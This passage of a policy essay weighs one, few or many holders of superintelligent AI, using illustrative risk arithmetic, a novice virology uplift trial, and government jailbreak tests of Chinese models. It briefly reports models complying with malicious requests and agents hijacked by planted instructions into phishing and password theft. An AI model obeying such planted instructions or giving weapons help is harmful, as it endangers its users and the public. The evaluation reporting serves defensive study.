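Loss of control could end in human extinction in all three cases, so that possibility alone doesn't distinguish them. More holders would mean more chances for one of them to make a fatal mistake. A sole holder would face no pressure from rivals to rush, though it would have had to rush to gain its monopoly.

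The worst case if AI spreads to individuals is nearly as bad. Bostrom imagines a pathogen that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions from a single release. He thinks civilisation would probably last no more than a few years once that became possible. He adds that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, had sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

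The Center on Long-Term Risk's war scenarios include AI systems making new weapons of mass destruction that are inherently destabilising. Deterrence could therefore weaken as states acquired more of these weapons. It would also weaken as more states acquired them, because the victim of an anonymous attack would know whom to suspect if there were two holders but might not if there were 30.

Keeping a model secret has an advantage at the start because the government can still publish it later, whereas it can't take back a published model. That advantage is real only if the government would later give up its control, and a government with a monopoly might have no reason to.

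### What changes as holders multiply

A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. If each of n holders has an independent yearly chance p of catastrophic misuse, the chance that at least one of them misuses the technology in a given year is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at an invented 0.1 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Holders | Chance of catastrophic misuse in one year | Chance in ten years |
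|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

On these numbers, a second or third state adds little risk, while a thousand holders make disaster almost certain. But the calculation leaves out the differences between holders and their effects on one another.

Defences lower the risk from every holder. If they stopped 99 per cent of attempts to cause a catastrophe, a thousand holders would be about as dangerous as ten would be without defences, and the chance of catastrophe would be 1 per cent a year. Defences would have to stop 99.9 per cent of attempts to make a thousand holders as safe as one would be without them.

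Access also varies. If ten of the thousand holders have the full technology and the other 990 have weaker systems that make catastrophic misuse a hundred times less likely, the yearly chance of it falls from 63 to 2 per cent. About half of the remaining risk comes from the weaker systems, because there are so many of them.

Who the holders are matters as well. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At exactly one in a million, a thousand randomly chosen people would have a 0.1 per cent chance of including such a person, and a million would have a 63 per cent chance. Real holders would not be a random sample, because a laboratory can vet its staff, while people who want to cause a massacre are unusually likely to seek out a model that will help them.

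The result also depends on whether the holders' failures are correlated. If all thousand ran copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, so that they all failed in the same year or not at all, the yearly chance of any catastrophe would be only 0.1 per cent, but a thousand would happen at once. The average number of disasters a year would not change.

Holders could also restrain each other. If fear of retaliation cut each of two states' chance of misuse from 0.1 to 0.04 per cent a year, their combined risk would be about 0.08 per cent, slightly lower than a single holder's. A second holder reduces the total risk whenever its presence cuts each state's own risk by more than half. It raises the total if the rivalry makes both states more reckless, as it would in Bostrom's scenario where a first strike is safe.

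This calculation leaves out tyranny, since a sole holder can oppress the world without causing anything counted as a catastrophe. Tyranny needs a separate estimate because the danger comes from a lack of rivals and shrinks as the number of holders grows. If a monopoly has a 20 per cent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny and ten holders have a 2 per cent chance, moving from one holder to ten lowers the chance of tyranny by 18 percentage points but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse over ten years by about 8.5 points. On these figures, ten holders are the better choice unless the misuse would be more than about twice as bad as the tyranny.

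Over a century, the conclusion reverses. With ten holders instead of one, the chance of misuse is about 54 percentage points higher, because the risk accumulates every year, while the chance of tyranny is still only 18 points lower. Ten holders are then better only if the misuse would be less than a third as bad as the tyranny. Some people might still judge that it would be, since survivors could rebuild after losing 15 per cent of humanity but might never escape a permanent dictatorship. For everyone else, proliferation looks acceptable in the long run only if defences keep improving.

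### What present models let people do

Nobody has measured the 0.1 per cent in these examples, but there is some evidence about how much today's AI helps people do dangerous things. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the idea of the malicious mentor in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

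For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

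There were signs of a modest benefit from AI, as more people in the AI group than in the other group reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In cell culture, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have hindered the novices slightly or more than doubled their chances.

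The transcripts help explain why the benefit was small. The models gave useful instructions for cell culture but often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and reagents for cloning. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into virologists. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists or newer models, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect on such a rare outcome. Nine novices completed the sequence in eight weeks, five of them without AI. They had a laboratory that a terrorist would have to build or infiltrate, but their success shows that lack of experience is not a complete barrier. Mitre makes a similar distinction between knowing how to build a weapon and building one, and adds that AI agents may increasingly help with the building.

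Safeguards are the main barrier to misuse of a model that people can access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, ran the jailbreak test that Anthropic cited against DeepSeek. R1-0528, the company's most secure model according to NIST, complied with 94 per cent of the malicious requests. Weak safeguards can also let attackers take control of an innocent user's AI. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole their users' passwords.

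Later Chinese models have done better on some tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten tasks that requested working attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not test whether the answers were right, so the biological result reflects willingness more than ability.

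The result on cyberattacks is more worrying because it covers both. GLM-5.2 had roughly the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. It was still far from the frontier. On a test of building attacks from known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it scored 21 per cent, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent.

Refusals matter less for open-weight models because anyone who runs one on their own machines can remove its safeguards. The model's capabilities are a better guide to the danger than its refusals, and the best one available. An earlier test by CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was worse at cyber tasks than GPT-5 but better than previous open models. A month after its release, people had downloaded it less than a twentieth as often as OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, at the same age. Low download numbers limit a model's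 commercial influence but offer little protection against misuse, since a criminal needs only one copy.

### The case for restricting access

Supporters of restriction argue that deterrence doesn't work on everyone. Some people would release a pathogen even if the police were certain to catch them. The only protection against these people is to stop them from getting the weapon or from using it.

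They also have a reason to start early, because the number of chips needed for a given capability keeps falling. Inspectors can watch a few dozen large data centres without disturbing most people's lives, but once ordinary computers can provide the same capability, they would have to watch almost everyone.

The history of nuclear weapons gives some reason to hope that proliferation can be limited. Bostrom counts nine nuclear-armed states more than 70 years after Hiroshima, a number kept low partly by treaties, and no group outside government is known to have had a bomb. But a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and impossible to copy. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. They are much more common, and someone who steals a trained model can use it without the chips that trained it.

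If restriction failed, the fallback would be surveillance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI flags suspicious behaviour, and an official decides whether to send the police. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global output.

Errors would be a bigger problem than the price. Bostrom suggests that after losing a few cities, people might accept imprisoning 100 innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter and the system catches them all, it meets that standard only if it wrongly imprisons at most one innocent person in 10,000. At a rate of one in 1,000, it would imprison about eight million innocent people worldwide.

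Whoever ran a mass surveillance system could also use it to crush all opposition. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion, and with superintelligence it would be ideal for locking in their rule. An authoritarian state could build such a system more easily than a democracy, and the threat of terrorism would give it a respectable reason to demand that other countries build one too. Harsh surveillance might also drive some people to violence and add to the apocalyptic residual. Watching citizens would do little to prevent war. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people.

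Some supporters of a monopoly accept the concentration of power because superintelligence could make everyone rich. A tiny share of the new wealth would give all of humanity a comfortable life, so a few generous people among the rulers might be enough to provide it. This is plausible for material comfort, but people would have no way to keep that comfort if the rulers changed their minds.

Fear of a monopoly is also dangerous, because it can lead people to take catastrophic risks. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom thinks that if they had found a 1 per cent chance that it would, and had needed ten more years to settle the question, the project's leaders might have gone ahead rather than risk a Nazi monopoly on the bomb. A policy that limits superintelligence to a few actors could give everyone else the same reason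 to take such a risk.

### The case for resilience

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, thinks nonproliferation is the wrong basis for dealing with AI misuse. As the cost of matching a new capability falls, a government would need increasingly intrusive controls to keep it restricted permanently. She would use the time before the capability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare society. Hospitals could get better at detecting outbreaks, and software companies could find and fix security flaws before criminals had the same tools.

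The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. The same polite email asking someone to open an attachment may be ordinary office work or the start of a fraud. They would put most of the defences outside the model, in email filters, software updates and checks on the materials that an attacker needs. These work whichever model the attacker used, or if he used none.

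They also argue that nonproliferation creates weaknesses of its own. If governments allow only a few companies to build powerful models, everyone will depend on those companies, and one flaw could affect hospitals, banks and armies at the same time. This is the correlation problem from the earlier calculation, caused here by too few companies having access to the technology needed to build the models.

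Resilience, unlike restriction, can also give people some protection from a state that alone has superintelligence. A secure computer network, for example, protects its owner from foreign governments as well as criminals. But defences built by ordinary states may be useless against a superintelligence, and the state that has one could forbid others to build such defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan, like Ding, expect AI to spread through society over decades, and they call it a "normal technology". Their case is strong if that is right. Toner's case depends less on slow progress, but it holds only if the buffer is long enough. The present lag of roughly four months between open and closed models is long enough to repair many software flaws, as the makers of Firefox did with the help of Mythos Preview, but not to design, test and manufacture a vaccine for a whole population. If AI research sped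 up tenfold, the same four months might cover several generations of models.

### Attack and defence

Much of this disagreement is about the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack compared with defending. The balance differs from field to field. Modern encryption favours the defender, because a laptop can encrypt a message in a fraction of a second and all the world's computers could not break the encryption in a lifetime. Long-range missiles favour the attacker, because a missile costs much less than a reliable defence against it.

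Biology probably favours the attacker more than software does. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of computers overnight. A pathogen copies itself, while each dose of vaccine needs a factory to make it and a person willing to take it. An attacker can also choose the weakest point. If a country has defences against ten different pathogens and each works 95 per cent of the time, an attacker who releases all ten has about a 40 per cent chance that at least one gets through. Broad defences such as good air filters reduce this advantage because they protect against many airborne diseases, including ones that nobody has yet identified.

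The cost of an attack matters as much as its chance of success. If superintelligence favours defenders, small groups can do little harm and even a sole holder will struggle to conquer anyone, so both dangers shrink. If it favours attackers but the weapons are so expensive that only large states can afford them, a few states may be able to deter each other, and proliferation among states may be safer than monopoly. If it favours attackers and the weapons are cheap, a thousand holders would be intolerable, and restricting access might be justified even at a high risk of tyranny.

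People who fear monopoly are often thinking of expensive weapons, while people who fear proliferation are thinking of cheap ones. Both could be right, but about different technologies. A superintelligence might make cyber defence much stronger and also reveal an easy way to make a pathogen. It would then be reasonable to share its work on software and restrict access to its work on pathogens.

Bostrom recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection comes first. A state with a short lead in superintelligence could use it to design vaccines and secure software for everyone before the weapons spread. That would be among the best uses of a temporary monopoly, but the same lead could give the state an advantage it never had to share.

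### Between one holder and thousands

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model first to people who can use it for defence, then to vetted customers and finally to everyone. At each stage, the developer can see how people misuse the model before more people get access. This fits well with Toner's buffer for cyberattacks, because defenders can do much of their work in weeks. It works less well if rivals release similar models without waiting. The developer also has to decide who counts as a defender, and an American company would probably include American banks but perhaps not Chinese ones.

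Governments can also leave AI fairly open and restrict what people need to turn its advice into a weapon. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA as a service, so that laboratories would not own the machines that make it. This would not protect against cyberattacks, but it would concentrate far less power than a monopoly on superintelligence.

The United States and China might agree to keep superintelligence from everybody else while each deterred the other. This would limit the number of holders to two and leave each with a rival. But the nearly four-fifths of humanity who live in neither country would have no more say than under a monopoly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 similarly divided states into those with nuclear weapons and those without. Most countries accepted it, partly in return for a promise of eventual disarmament that the nuclear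 powers have not kept.

Several states could instead control one system together. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled atomic energy. The Americans wanted the controls in place before they gave up their bombs, the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first, and the plan failed. A joint superintelligence would raise the same question of who gives up what first, and the country that housed the data centres might seize them.

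If the states could solve that problem, the voting rule would matter a great deal. Suppose three governments share control and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of wanting to use the system to dominate the world. The chance of domination is about 10 per cent if two votes are enough and 0.8 per cent if all three must agree. Real governments' choices would be less independent, and all three might be willing to dominate the countries outside the agreement. Unanimity would also make it harder to respond to an emergency, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen. If each government had a 10 per cent chance of voting against the response, the response would be blocked 27 per cent of the time under unanimity but about 3 per cent under majority rule.
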